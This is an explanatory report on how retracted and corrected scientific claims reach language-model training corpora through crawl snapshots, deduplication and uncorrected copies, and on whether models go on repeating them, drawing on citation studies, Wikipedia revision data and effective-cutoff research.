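# Do corrected falsehoods persist in language models trained on uncorrected copies?

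## What does it mean for a corrected falsehood to persist in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, its *training corpus*, most of which usually comes from the public web. Publishers frequently correct or withdraw what they put on the web, but earlier copies often stay online, and the people who assemble training corpora collect them along with everything else.

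Suppose a medical journal publishes a trial in which a supplement halved the risk of stroke, then retracts it two years later because the researchers had invented the data. A copy that doesn't mention the retraction remains on a university server, and a web crawler downloads it. A model trained on that crawl later tells a user that the supplement halves the risk of stroke. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes a roughly similar example, in which Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered confidently without properly accounting for later revisions or retractions.

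### From web page to training corpus

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages published in dated instalments called *crawl snapshots*. The April 2026 snapshot holds 2.19 billion pages, which Common Crawl fetched between 10 and 23 April. About 660 million of the addresses were new to the archive. The crawler had visited the other 1.5 billion or so before, and their text may have changed since.

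Many developers don't disclose how they handle these snapshots. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole recipe for the model family just mentioned, so that family makes a good example. They started from 104 snapshots running to the end of 2024.

The first step is text extraction: software strips away menus, hidden elements and styling, and keeps what it takes to be the main text. Extractors differ in how they decide. One popular extractor, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and sorts them by features such as length, density of links and frequency of common words, as Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, explain. A retraction banner is a short block with a link in it, so by those criteria it looks a lot like a menu. (The Olmo team used a different extractor, Resiliparse, which works from simple rules about HTML tags.)

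The team then filtered out spam, adult content, non-English text, and documents that were too short or too long, which reduced the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Retraction notices are often only a paragraph long, so the minimum length could have removed some of them.

*Deduplication* is the removal of identical or nearly identical documents. Removing exact copies reduced the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across documents. The removal of near-copies matters most for corrections. Software can measure the similarity of two documents with the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number that occur in either. For example, a ten-page paper of 5,000 words might have a marked version with a header such as "RETRACTED ON 12 MARCH 2025"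 on every page. If the elements are runs of five words, the headers break up about 40 of the original 5,000 runs and add about 90 new ones. The two versions then share 4,960 runs out of 5,090, a similarity of 97 per cent. The Olmo team set its threshold for academic PDFs at 75 per cent, so the two versions would count as duplicates and one would be removed.

In the web data, the team kept the member of each cluster with the latest crawl date. This rule may favour corrections on average, but the crawl date records when a page was collected, not when its text was written or revised. If the crawler reached the publisher's marked copy in March and the university server's unmarked copy in June, the rule keeps the unmarked copy.

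In the last step, mixing, the team sorted web documents by topic and quality score, dropped the lowest-scoring ones, and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The score measures how closely a document resembles sample texts that the team had picked as good, so a fluent paper with invented data can score well. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), of which 76 per cent came from Common Crawl and nearly 14 per cent from academic PDFs.

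The sources end on different dates, with the web pages running to December 2024, the Wikipedia text to March 2023, and the papers from the preprint server arXiv to April 2023. It therefore helps to distinguish a model's *reported cutoff*, the date up to which the developer says the training data runs, from its *effective cutoff* for a given source, the date of the version of that source that best matches the model's knowledge.

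### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads the corpus and, for each token $x_t$, training adjusts its parameters so as to reduce

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. Every copy of the stroke paper therefore makes its finding a slightly more probable continuation of sentences about that supplement. The retraction notice is just more text to predict. It has no special authority over the paper, and the procedure has no place to record that a document no longer stands.

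*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text. For Olmo 3, it included sample conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good output. The model can pick up a false claim at this stage if a sample answer contains it. More often, fine-tuning probably affects how the model presents what it learned earlier, such as whether it adds a caveat to a medical claim.

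*Retrieval* gives a model documents to use while it answers, often from a web search, without changing its parameters. This makes the answers hard to interpret as evidence about training. If a chatbot with web search correctly warns that the journal retracted the stroke trial, it may have just found the notice, and might have recommended the supplement without the search. If it gets the answer wrong, the search may have turned up the university's copy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests these abilities separately. One set of questions allows no outside tools, another provides a search tool, and a third provides a document that the answer must stick to. Only the first kind of test isolates what a model learned in training. It is best run on *open-weight models*, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without web access.

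### What each kind of correction leaves for a crawler

A *retraction* is a publisher's formal withdrawal of a paper. The paper normally stays online. The American standards body NISO asks publishers, in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), to put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, watermark the PDF, add the retraction date to the first page and the running header, and link the paper to a separate notice. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, wants the notice outside any paywall, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A crawler visiting a publisher that follows these practices finds a marked paper and a notice. But the NISO practice is voluntary, and it covers the copies that the publisher controls or can trace. NISO concedes that a publisher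 may not always know where related content is. An *uncorrected copy* is a copy that carries no sign of its later correction or withdrawal.

Preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, differ in what they keep after a paper is withdrawn or retracted. bioRxiv keeps a withdrawn paper available and adds a "Withdrawn" watermark to the PDFs of all earlier versions (*Preprint withdrawals*, 2023). On arXiv, a withdrawal creates a new version that contains only the reason, and the full text of earlier versions can still be downloaded. arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article* describes a warning banner on the web page for those versions but no mark on the files themselves. When a journal retracts the matching article, SSRN may remove both the PDF and the abstract and leave a notice with a link (*SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*). A crawler that goes straight to an old PDF could therefore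 get a labelled paper, an unlabelled one or nothing, depending on the server.

A correction notice deals with an error that does not invalidate the whole paper. *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires a notice that details the changes, a new version of the article, and an archive of the old versions, each with a prominent pointer to the newer one. A crawler can therefore find three documents, one of which still contains the error. The distinction between correction and retraction is not always clear. PubMed, the index of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), counts the retraction of a single graph or table as an erratum, according to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*.

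A silent edit comes with no notice. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) defines a stealth correction as at least one change to a published article without a correction note or any other indicator. The new text replaces the old at the same address. Somebody who later compares two crawl snapshots can see that the page changed, but can only guess from the dates which version the publisher now stands by.

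A *takedown* removes the page or file from the place where it was published. Later visits to that address usually bring back an error code, and Common Crawl files such failed requests separately from its page captures. The later snapshots then contain neither the claim nor any explanation of its absence, while the earlier ones still contain the claim. (Journals do occasionally remove a paper's full text, for example under a court order. NISO's advice in that case is to leave a stub with the title and authors.)

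The last kind of correction is a separate article, written by someone else, that debunks the claim and leaves the original page unchanged. PubMed links substantive critical comments to the articles they address, but the link is stored in PubMed's record, so a crawler that collects the two texts from two websites gets two unconnected documents that disagree.

### Three meanings of "persist"

In the weakest sense, a falsehood persists if the model can reproduce it. A tester can check this by giving the model the title of the stroke paper, or the opening lines of its abstract, and seeing whether it states the finding. A positive result shows little more than that the claim left a trace in the parameters, because a model that could explain why the journal retracted the trial would also reproduce the finding.

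A model is more worrying if it asserts the claim by default, when a user asks whether the supplement prevents strokes without mentioning the paper or its retraction. Testing for this requires several neutral questions in varied wordings, since a single answer may depend on how the question was phrased. Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, acknowledges. It looks instead for answers that stay consistent across related questions. Below, *belief* means that kind of consistency and implies nothing about an inner life.

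In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised more demanding tests to distinguish belief from mere repetition in models they had deliberately trained to accept false facts. One of these was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, a task that requires a temperature without directly asking for one. They also asked about the safety rules of commercial bakeries, told the model that its recent training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the planted fact for four turns. The same tests would also work for a retracted finding.

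The third meaning is that the model has learned the claim but not that it was withdrawn. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tests for this by asking open-weight models, offline, whether a given article has been retracted. It also asks about articles that no journal has retracted. This second group is essential because if a model answers "retracted" for 60 per cent of the retracted papers and 60 per cent of the unretracted ones, its answers don't distinguish between the two.

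A model can fail one of these tests and pass another. It might report the retraction when asked about the paper, yet recommend the supplement to a user who asks only about strokes. In that case a different prompt might bring out the retraction, and changing a prompt is much easier than teaching the model something it never learned. In principle, a model with no information about the retraction may also never assert the finding, because the corpus contains a dozen better trials that found no effect.

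### False, outdated and merely retracted

A claim can be wrong today even though it was correct when published. For example, a 2019 article may name a prime minister who has since left office. ICMJE makes this distinction for journals, reserving corrections for errors of fact that "should have been recognized at the time of publication" and not counting evolving science as an error.

Outdated facts are convenient for experiments because they are plentiful and have clear dates, but they are only a proxy for falsehoods. An old article and a new one that name different prime ministers can both be true, and a model can fit both by attaching a date to each. The invented stroke trial was false the day it appeared, so no date reconciles the paper with its retraction. The amount of new text also differs. A change of government produces many articles that name the new prime minister, though few of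 them deny that the old one still holds office. A retraction may produce one short notice, which has to repeat the title of the paper it withdraws. An experiment on outdated facts can therefore show whether newer text displaces older text in a model, but not, by itself, whether a retraction would do the same. My guess, based only on the volume of text, is that retractions are less effective.

A retracted paper is not always false. COPE's guidelines call for retraction when nobody can verify who wrote a paper, and journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication. NLM's records do not separate retractions for honest error from those for misconduct. A model that repeats a finding from a retracted paper may be repeating a true claim that has lost one source of support. The finding counts as a persistent falsehood only if it is wrong or invented.

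### Where a correction can get lost

Between the publisher's decision and the model's answer, a correction can fail to get through at any of these points:

1. Other sites and later papers go on repeating the claim without mentioning the retraction.
2. A new training corpus includes a version of the page from before the correction.
3. A takedown clears the original address but leaves copies elsewhere.
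4. Extraction, filtering or deduplication discards the label or the notice and keeps the claim.
5. The claim and its correction both reach the model, and training leaves the claim the stronger of the two.
6. The model can report the retraction, but still gives the finding as fact when nobody asks about the paper.
7. A search tool fetches an uncorrected copy while the model is answering.
8. The next model learns from the same old documents, or from text that an earlier model wrote.
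9. A developer tries to repair the model after training, and the repair works for some wordings of the question but not for others.

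## How long do retracted claims stay in circulation?

A paper has often been public for a year or more before a journal retracts it. Its claim can continue to circulate after the retraction because other websites keep copies without a notice, and later texts repeat the finding without mentioning the retraction. A crawler that never reaches the journal's page can collect the claim from either source.

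Most of the evidence on both routes comes from researchers who study citations and library records. Few of them were considering language models, so their figures describe the material available to collect and only indirectly indicate what a training corpus contains.

### The wait before a retraction

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020 and found that about 55 per cent had been retracted within two years of publication. Other retractions took decades. In 2020, for example, a journal retracted a paper from 1975. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) found a median of 550 days between publication and retraction for 335 retracted articles about AI. No copy carries a retraction notice during that period, so any crawl snapshot taken then contains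 the claim without a warning, even if the publisher later marks the paper properly.

The wait is shorter in some fields. Shepperd and Yousefi (2023), in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, used the database of Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks retractions, and found a median of only 68 days for 2,816 computer science papers. (The mean was 417 days, because a minority took very long.)

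### Copies without a notice

Publishers regularly leave some retracted papers unmarked, even in their own copies, which should be the easiest to mark. Hsiao and Schneider list several earlier checks. In one sample, 52 of 233 retracted papers (22 per cent) had no watermark or clear label, and in a later one 15 of 123 (12 per cent) had none. In another, 132 of 150 PDFs had a label, but only 109 of 148 papers had a link to the retraction notice. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that more than 20 per cent of full texts in eye research were unmarked on publishers' sites. The samples come from different fields and years, so they don't establish a trend.

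Other copies are harder to control. Shepperd and Yousefi looked up 120 retracted computer science papers on Google Scholar and counted the versions online. The median was three and the maximum 18, often in university archives or on preprint servers. Only 98 of the papers had at least one version clearly labelled as retracted, and even those may have other copies with no label.

Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, searched three databases for Covid-19 studies that journals or preprint servers had retracted or withdrawn by 19 December 2020, and found 46. Of these, 27 were still online in their original form and not marked as retracted or withdrawn, 15 as full text and 12 as an abstract only. Eight of the full texts were on the same preprint servers that had withdrawn them. Seven, including four of those eight, were on ResearchGate,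 a networking site where researchers share papers. PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, still had the full text of an article that the journal had removed from its own site. The World Health Organization's collection of Covid literature had two unmarked abstracts.

For eight of 12 withdrawn articles on bioRxiv and its medical sister site medRxiv, the download button led to an original that wasn't marked as withdrawn. bioRxiv's later watermarking policy would fix this on its own server if it also covers old withdrawals, but it would not affect the copies on ResearchGate.

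The most widely copied of the 46 was a journal article that claimed a link between 5G phone technology and the coronavirus. The journal retracted it on 24 July 2020. Frampton and colleagues found it on up to 47 websites in early September and on 60 by 19 December. In June 2021 the total was still 60, because three sites had dropped the article and three new ones had posted it.

Deduplication would probably reduce the sixty copies in a training corpus to one or a few. But because unmarked copies far outnumber the journal's single version, what remains will most likely be unmarked.

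The sample is small and comes from a year when researchers published in a hurry. A third of the articles were preprints, which had no common retraction guidelines at the time. Some sites may have improved their labelling since the study, but the way people share papers has not made it any easier for journals to find PDFs on other websites.

A label may also give very little information about the claim. Frampton and colleagues found no stated reason for retracting 15 of the 46 Covid articles. Shepperd and Yousefi found little or no public information about the reason for 56 per cent of retractions in computer science, against 26 per cent in other fields. The stated reason for retracting the 5G article was manipulated peer review. A person or a model that read both the article and that reason would learn that the journal had withdrawn the article, but not that the link to 5G was baseless.

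### Databases that disagree about what is retracted

Readers, librarians and website owners often learn of a retraction from a bibliographic database, but these databases list different papers as retracted. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined the records of Crossref (which registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers), Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024) report in *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* that the combined list contained 49,924 DOIs as of April 2023. For 10,512 publications, or 21 per cent of the list, at least one source marked the item as retracted while another covered it without doing so. The retraction label was missing for 32 per cent of the relevant items in Scopus, 7 per cent in Crossref and 4 per cent in Web of Science.

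Some of the disagreement comes from retraction notices that a database had apparently mislabelled as retracted papers. Schneider and colleagues checked 201 items from the list by hand and found only 115 retracted papers, along with 59 retraction notices. It is correct to leave the "retracted" label off a notice, so the 21 per cent figure overstates how often a database misses a real retraction.

*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a larger comparison covering 11 databases and 85,392 items, similarly reports low agreement, even when counting only the publications each database covers. Hsiao and Schneider describe a check of 150 retracted papers in which PubMed labelled all of them as retracted and CINAHL, an index of nursing literature, labelled none.

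OpenAIRE, a newer European project that links records of publications, data and projects in one open graph, has the same problem. Stade and Williams (2026), in *Retraction without Traction*, point out that its schema has no field for retraction status, although Crossref already supplies the information. They worry particularly about AI research assistants, which often read such records instead of the papers. The gaps also matter for anyone hoping to clean a training corpus with a list of retractions, because the result will depend on the list's source.

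### Later papers that repeat the finding

A paper correctly marked as retracted can still spread its claim through the papers that cite it. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched the whole Retraction Watch database against OpenCitations, an open index of citations. Of about 970,000 citations with a usable date, a third (323,756) came after the retraction. Half of those came more than 614 days after it. Some of the earliest must be from papers already in press, but publishing delays can't explain the quarter that came more than 1,541 days after retraction.

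The typical retracted paper is cited little after its retraction, but a few are cited heavily. Thornhill found a median of three later citations among the papers that had any. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in the OpenAlex index. Later works were still citing 212 of those (53 per cent) a year or more after the retraction, but a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 citations.

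Hsiao and Schneider measured how often authors acknowledge a retraction when they cite the retracted paper, which citation counts don't show. They collected the sentences and table entries that cited retracted papers in open-access articles in PubMed Central, using only articles published after the calendar year of the retraction so that authors had time to hear about it. In 722 of the 13,252 passages, or 5.4 per cent, the authors acknowledged the retraction.

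They searched for word stems such as "retract" and "withdr" in the passage and in the five sentences on either side, checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice, and read every hit. If one passage in an article mentioned the retraction, they counted the article's other passages about the same paper as mentioning it too. They would have missed an author who called a study "discredited" without using any of the search words, so the real share may be somewhat higher, but probably not much. Most earlier counts for ordinary retracted papers in their review lie between 1 and 8 per cent. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, checked 478 later citations in a field with many fraudulent papers and found that 19, or 4 per cent, noted the retraction.

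A paper can cite a retracted study without repeating its claim, and many citations are passing mentions in an introduction. But Shepperd and Yousefi cite an earlier analysis of eight papers retracted for manipulated data or images, in which 83 per cent of the later citations were positive and 5 per cent negative. Zhu and colleagues found 14 research articles that used a retracted paper in their methods, including one that put the retracted data into a new analysis.

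Reviews are a more serious case, because they restate findings as settled knowledge. About 30 per cent of the computer science papers in Shepperd and Yousefi's sample had a citation from at least one systematic review, and one retracted study appeared in four. Such reviews are rarely corrected later. They also describe a trial in which researchers identified 88 publications that had cited retracted work and emailed their authors up to three times. A year later, nine of the 88 had published a notification.

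A retracted claim can also spread without any citation of the retracted paper. In a case study that Hsiao and Schneider summarise, 35 papers described the methods or results of one retracted paper after its retraction, and 161 further citations pointed to those 35. In 23 of the 161, the author relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Searching texts for the titles or DOIs on a list of retractions would miss such cases.

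Publicity greatly affects how often citations mention a retraction. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, is perhaps the best-known retraction in medicine. The journal retracted it in part in 2004 and in full in 2010. According to figures Hsiao and Schneider collected, 38 per cent of its citations mentioned a retraction between 2005 and 2010, and 72 per cent did from 2011 to 2018. For two prominent Covid-19 papers, the share was 47.5 per cent. A corpus of scientific text should therefore contain many warnings about Wakefield's paper but hardly any about an obscure retracted paper on lung cancer. This makes famous retractions a poor test of whether a model learns about retractions in general.

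#### Do retracted papers eventually fade?

Retracted papers tend to stop being cited over time, though retraction may not be the main reason. Hsiao and Schneider call a paper active in a given year if it is cited that year or later. At most about half of the papers retracted before 2014 were still active in 2018. The active share of all retracted papers fell from 80 per cent in 2013 to 25 per cent in 2020.

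The share also fell from 60 to 26 per cent among unretracted papers with the same publication years and citation counts, because most papers go out of use as they age. The definition also exaggerates the fall, because the data end in August 2020. A paper cited in 2018 but not again until 2022 counts as inactive from 2019.

Other comparisons suggest that retraction slows citation somewhat. Hsiao and Schneider mention a study of 250 papers, with equally long periods before and after retraction, in which citations declined for 240. Zhu and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of their retracted papers with any citations had more after retraction than before, and they conclude that retraction did not reduce citation. But when they compared retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same journals, the retracted papers had lower odds of gaining more citations after the retraction date than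 before it (an odds ratio of 0.62).

The decline in citations of retracted papers helps a training corpus less than it helps science. When researchers stop citing a paper, they stop repeating its claims, but the articles that already repeated them stay online. A corpus includes articles from 2012 alongside articles from 2024, and nothing in the 2012 article shows that researchers have since stopped relying on the claim.

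### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a different case, because anyone can correct a page at any time and the correction replaces the old text. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) used revision histories to reconstruct how quickly this happens on the English edition. They found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on 900 pages. Editors had added 608 of the citations before the retraction and another 237 afterwards without a warning in the text. The researchers class these two groups, 71.6 per cent of the total, as needing repair.

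The 237 cases are surprising because the publisher should have marked the paper as retracted by then. Shi and colleagues suspect that some Wikipedia editors work from an unmarked PDF they saved earlier, or copy a reference from another article without opening the source.

The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or almost 3.7 years, measured from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page until an editor removed the citation or put a warning in the main text. The calculation excludes 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction. It accounts for the 278 citations that were still uncorrected in October 2024, using the standard method for survival times in medicine.

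The median time to correction was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 (over seven years) in the life sciences. The researchers also modelled which other factors were associated with faster or slower correction, and they report the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that citations not yet corrected are being fixed at twice the rate.

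| Feature | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- |
| RetractionBot has flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The paper is open access | 1.68 |
| The page called the paper controversial from the start | 1.63 |
| More posts about the paper on Twitter/X | 1.62 |
| More categories on the Wikipedia page | 1.27 |
| More academic citations of the paper | 0.85 |

The figures for posts, categories and academic citations are for an increase of one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. RetractionBot adds a warning to the reference list when a page cites a retracted paper. Shi and colleagues counted each citation as unflagged until the date of its flag, because a citation has to stay on the page long enough for the bot to reach it, which would make a simple comparison of flagged and unflagged citations misleading. The data are still observational, but a warning that shows editors exactly what to fix could plausibly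 lead them to fix it faster. The number of editors on a page made no detectable difference.

Two features of the measurement matter for language models. A warning in the reference list alone doesn't count as a correction. Counting it would shorten the lag, but the warning would help a model only if the software that prepares Wikipedia text for training keeps the reference list. The researchers also tracked citations rather than claims, and an editor can delete a reference but leave the sentence in place, with a different source or none.

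By their estimate, about two thirds of the citations that needed correcting were still uncorrected after 1,000 days. If a page already cited a paper when a journal retracted it in March 2021, there was therefore at least a two-in-three chance that the March 2023 version of the page in Olmo 3's training corpus still cited it without a warning in the text.

### From the literature to a training corpus

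This evidence doesn't establish how many retracted papers are in a model's training data. Citation indexes include paywalled articles, which a crawler may never retrieve in full, and Google Scholar may list copies on sites that block crawlers. Filtering and deduplication then change the proportions again, so the number has to be measured in the training corpus itself.

Gracia searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers in the open training corpus Dolma, for the titles and years of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, or roughly one in three. In health and biology, the share was nearly half. In a closer reading of 145 confirmed matches, 115 (79 per cent) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus.

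The matching seems reliable enough, with 145 of 150 test cases correct, although an earlier check fell short of the standard Gracia had set in advance. An AI model did the reading, and no human reviewed the retraction cases. Also, not all of the 12,200 papers make false claims. The retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27 per cent of the matches, fabricated or falsified data for 7 per cent, plagiarism for 11 per cent and duplicate publication for 10 per cent (a notice can give several reasons).

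Gracia also tried to count the papers in peS2o that cite a retracted paper after its retraction, but failed because only three of the 3,001 papers checked still had a reference list. Some papers acknowledge a retraction only in that list. In 159 of the 722 passages that Hsiao and Schneider counted as acknowledging a retraction, the only sign they detected was the retraction notice among the cited works. Without the reference list, such a passage reads like any other statement of the finding. How much of peS2o repeats retracted findings second-hand is still unknown.

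## Why do new training sets contain old versions of pages?

Developers rarely build a training set from the latest crawl alone, and they often combine snapshots going back ten years or more. A page captured in 2018 stays unchanged in that year's snapshot even if its publisher later corrects it. The latest crawl also contains old text, because many websites host copies of other people's pages and never update them. Deduplication removes some of the extra copies, but developers use it to save computing time and improve benchmark scores, and it does not select for the correct version.

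### Dating what a model has learned

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate which version of a source a model has learned, without access to its training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well different models predicted each version.

The measure is *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

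$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

the exponential of the average loss that training tries to reduce. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Text that a model has read in training, especially text it has read many times, tends to have a lower perplexity than comparable text it hasn't read. Suppose an article gave a town's population as 52,000 in 2019 and 54,000 in 2023. A model that mostly read the 2019 version will find that version slightly easier to predict.

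The difference for a single article is mostly noise, so the researchers averaged over all 5,000. They used the first 512 tokens of each article and discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the values in each month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The cutoff hardly changed when they used larger or smaller models from the same family, or only 100 articles.

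As a check, they ran a similar test on New York Times articles, grouped by month of publication. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, perplexity began to rise at about that point, as it should if the method works. They also searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training corpora for text resembling the Wikipedia articles, and assigned each match to the closest monthly version. They could then compare the count of each version in a corpus with the model's perplexity curve.

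The clearest result came from the Pile, a corpus that includes a Wikipedia *dump* (a copy of the whole encyclopedia on one date) from March 2020, repeated three times. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three families of models trained on the Pile, all matched the March 2020 versions best. Pythia also has a variant trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacks the deliberate repeats. That variant has no sharp minimum, and its best match is earlier because deduplication left older Wikipedia text from the web crawls as a larger share of its training data.

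FalconRW was trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus that excludes everything from wikipedia.org. Its perplexity was still low on versions of Wikipedia pages from late 2019 to early 2021, with a minimum around January 2020, because the model had learned Wikipedia's text from other websites that copy it. A retracted paper could also reach a model through copies on other sites, even if the developer excluded the journal's own site.

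#### The RedPajama result

The best-known example is RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. Over 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, although it includes a Wikipedia dump from March 2023. A model trained on RedPajama matched the versions from mid-2019 best.

New training sets contain old versions of pages partly because developers include old snapshots of the web. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus with one Common Crawl snapshot from each year from 2019 to 2023. The corpus also includes C4, a cleaned version of a single April 2019 crawl that many developers have reused. Together these make up more than a trillion of its 1.2 trillion tokens, while the Wikipedia dump makes up about 24 billion. With that mixture, most crawled copies of Wikipedia articles would predate 2023 even if every page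 had been up to date when the crawler fetched it.

The other cause is old text in new crawls. Cheng and colleagues report that a 2023 snapshot contains many versions dating back as far as 2016. The 80 per cent figure combines the two causes, so it doesn't measure how stale Common Crawl itself is. However, none of RedPajama's snapshots predates 2019, so any version from 2016 to 2018 must come from a page that was already out of date when it was crawled.

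Deduplication should have removed many of these extra copies but often failed. One article about the actor Adam Sandler appeared ten times, word for word, in RedPajama's crawl data. C4 contained two copies of an article about Natalie Portman that differed only in white space.

An effective cutoff is an average over thousands of heavily edited articles. It measures how well a model predicts their wording, so it doesn't establish that the model asserts the outdated version of any particular fact. The researchers also rescaled every perplexity curve to run from 0 to 1, which hides how much lower the perplexity was for the best month than for the others. They advise reading the result as a spread of dates rather than a single month.

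### Newer models

All of these models are several generations old. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on five newer models, all with a reported cutoff of December 2023.

| Model | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Months before the reported cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 | 63 |
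| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 55 |

The problem therefore still existed in 2024, and for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the gap was more than five years. These are small models, though, and the developers of the largest current ones may repeat recent Wikipedia text on purpose, as the Pile's developers did. Older versions of articles may also be slightly easier to predict for some unrelated reason, such as plainer wording. This would matter most where the curve is nearly flat.

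Other tests on the same models give much later dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues also gave models phrases such as "In 2015 there", varying the year, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the tense switches is an estimate of when the model's training text ends. Across 13 models, this estimate was off by only about ten months on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 2022, while the Wikipedia test gave May 2019.

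Models' knowledge of news events also extends later than the Wikipedia versions they match best. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025 and used a statistical method to find the event dates at which their scores suddenly dropped. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, that date was March 2023, almost four years after the Wikipedia versions that the base model matches best.

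A model can have learned about the events of early 2023 and still reproduce articles as they stood in 2019. This is probably because a news event produces new pages, which have no older versions to compete with, while a correction changes an existing page whose earlier versions are already in the archive. The Wikipedia test is therefore a better guide to corrections than a test about the news, and a reported cutoff is not much of a guide to either.

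Old text also affects models' answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the two OLMo 2 base models to complete sentences about 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Only 4 per cent of completions were current as of 2023, while 81 per cent gave a real but older answer. These older answers were once true, unlike claims that were false from the start. Old articles correctly described the Rio Olympics as the most recent, so part of the result may come from the models having no date to go by.

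Pęzik and colleagues found that many models' performance drops twice. Claude Sonnet 4's, for instance, drops at February 2023 and again at December 2024, just before its reported cutoff of January 2025. The researchers suggest that developers trained such models in stages with different data. That may be right for some models, but eleven models from nine developers have their first drop in the same month, February 2023. A quirk of the questions or a data source they all used seems more likely to explain this than nine developers separately choosing the same month.

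Both of these newer studies test models. No recent study seems to have searched the corpora themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did, so it's unclear how much of a 2026 training set consists of old versions of pages.

### How near-duplicate detection treats a correction

Whether an old version of a page and its correction both get into a corpus depends heavily on how similar they are by the measure used to remove near-copies. Most pipelines use a method called MinHash, because comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes its version of MinHash in enough detail to work out what happens to a corrected page.

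The software cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words, called *shingles*. A 1,000-word page has 996 of them. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same five words, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. When two documents are compared, any of the distinct shingles they contain between them is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The documents have the same minimum only if that shingle occurs in both. The probability that their minimums match is therefore the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two documents combined, which is the Jaccard similarity.

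FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If their similarity is $s$, a given group agrees with probability $s^8$, so the chance of a match is

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}.$$

This rises steeply, from 56 per cent at a similarity of 0.70 to 77 per cent at 0.75 and 98.8 per cent at 0.85.

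Suppose a publisher adds a 20-word retraction banner to the top of a 1,000-word page. The page keeps all 996 of its original shingles and gains 20 new ones, so the two versions have a similarity of 996/1,016, or 0.98, and are practically certain to match.

If an editor instead changes 100 words spaced evenly through the page, one in every ten, each change breaks five shingles. Only about 498 of the original 996 remain, and the new version has 498 new ones. The similarity is 498/1,494, or 0.33, and the software will almost always treat the versions as different documents. If the edits fall at random places, some break the same shingles and the similarity is a little higher, about 0.42.

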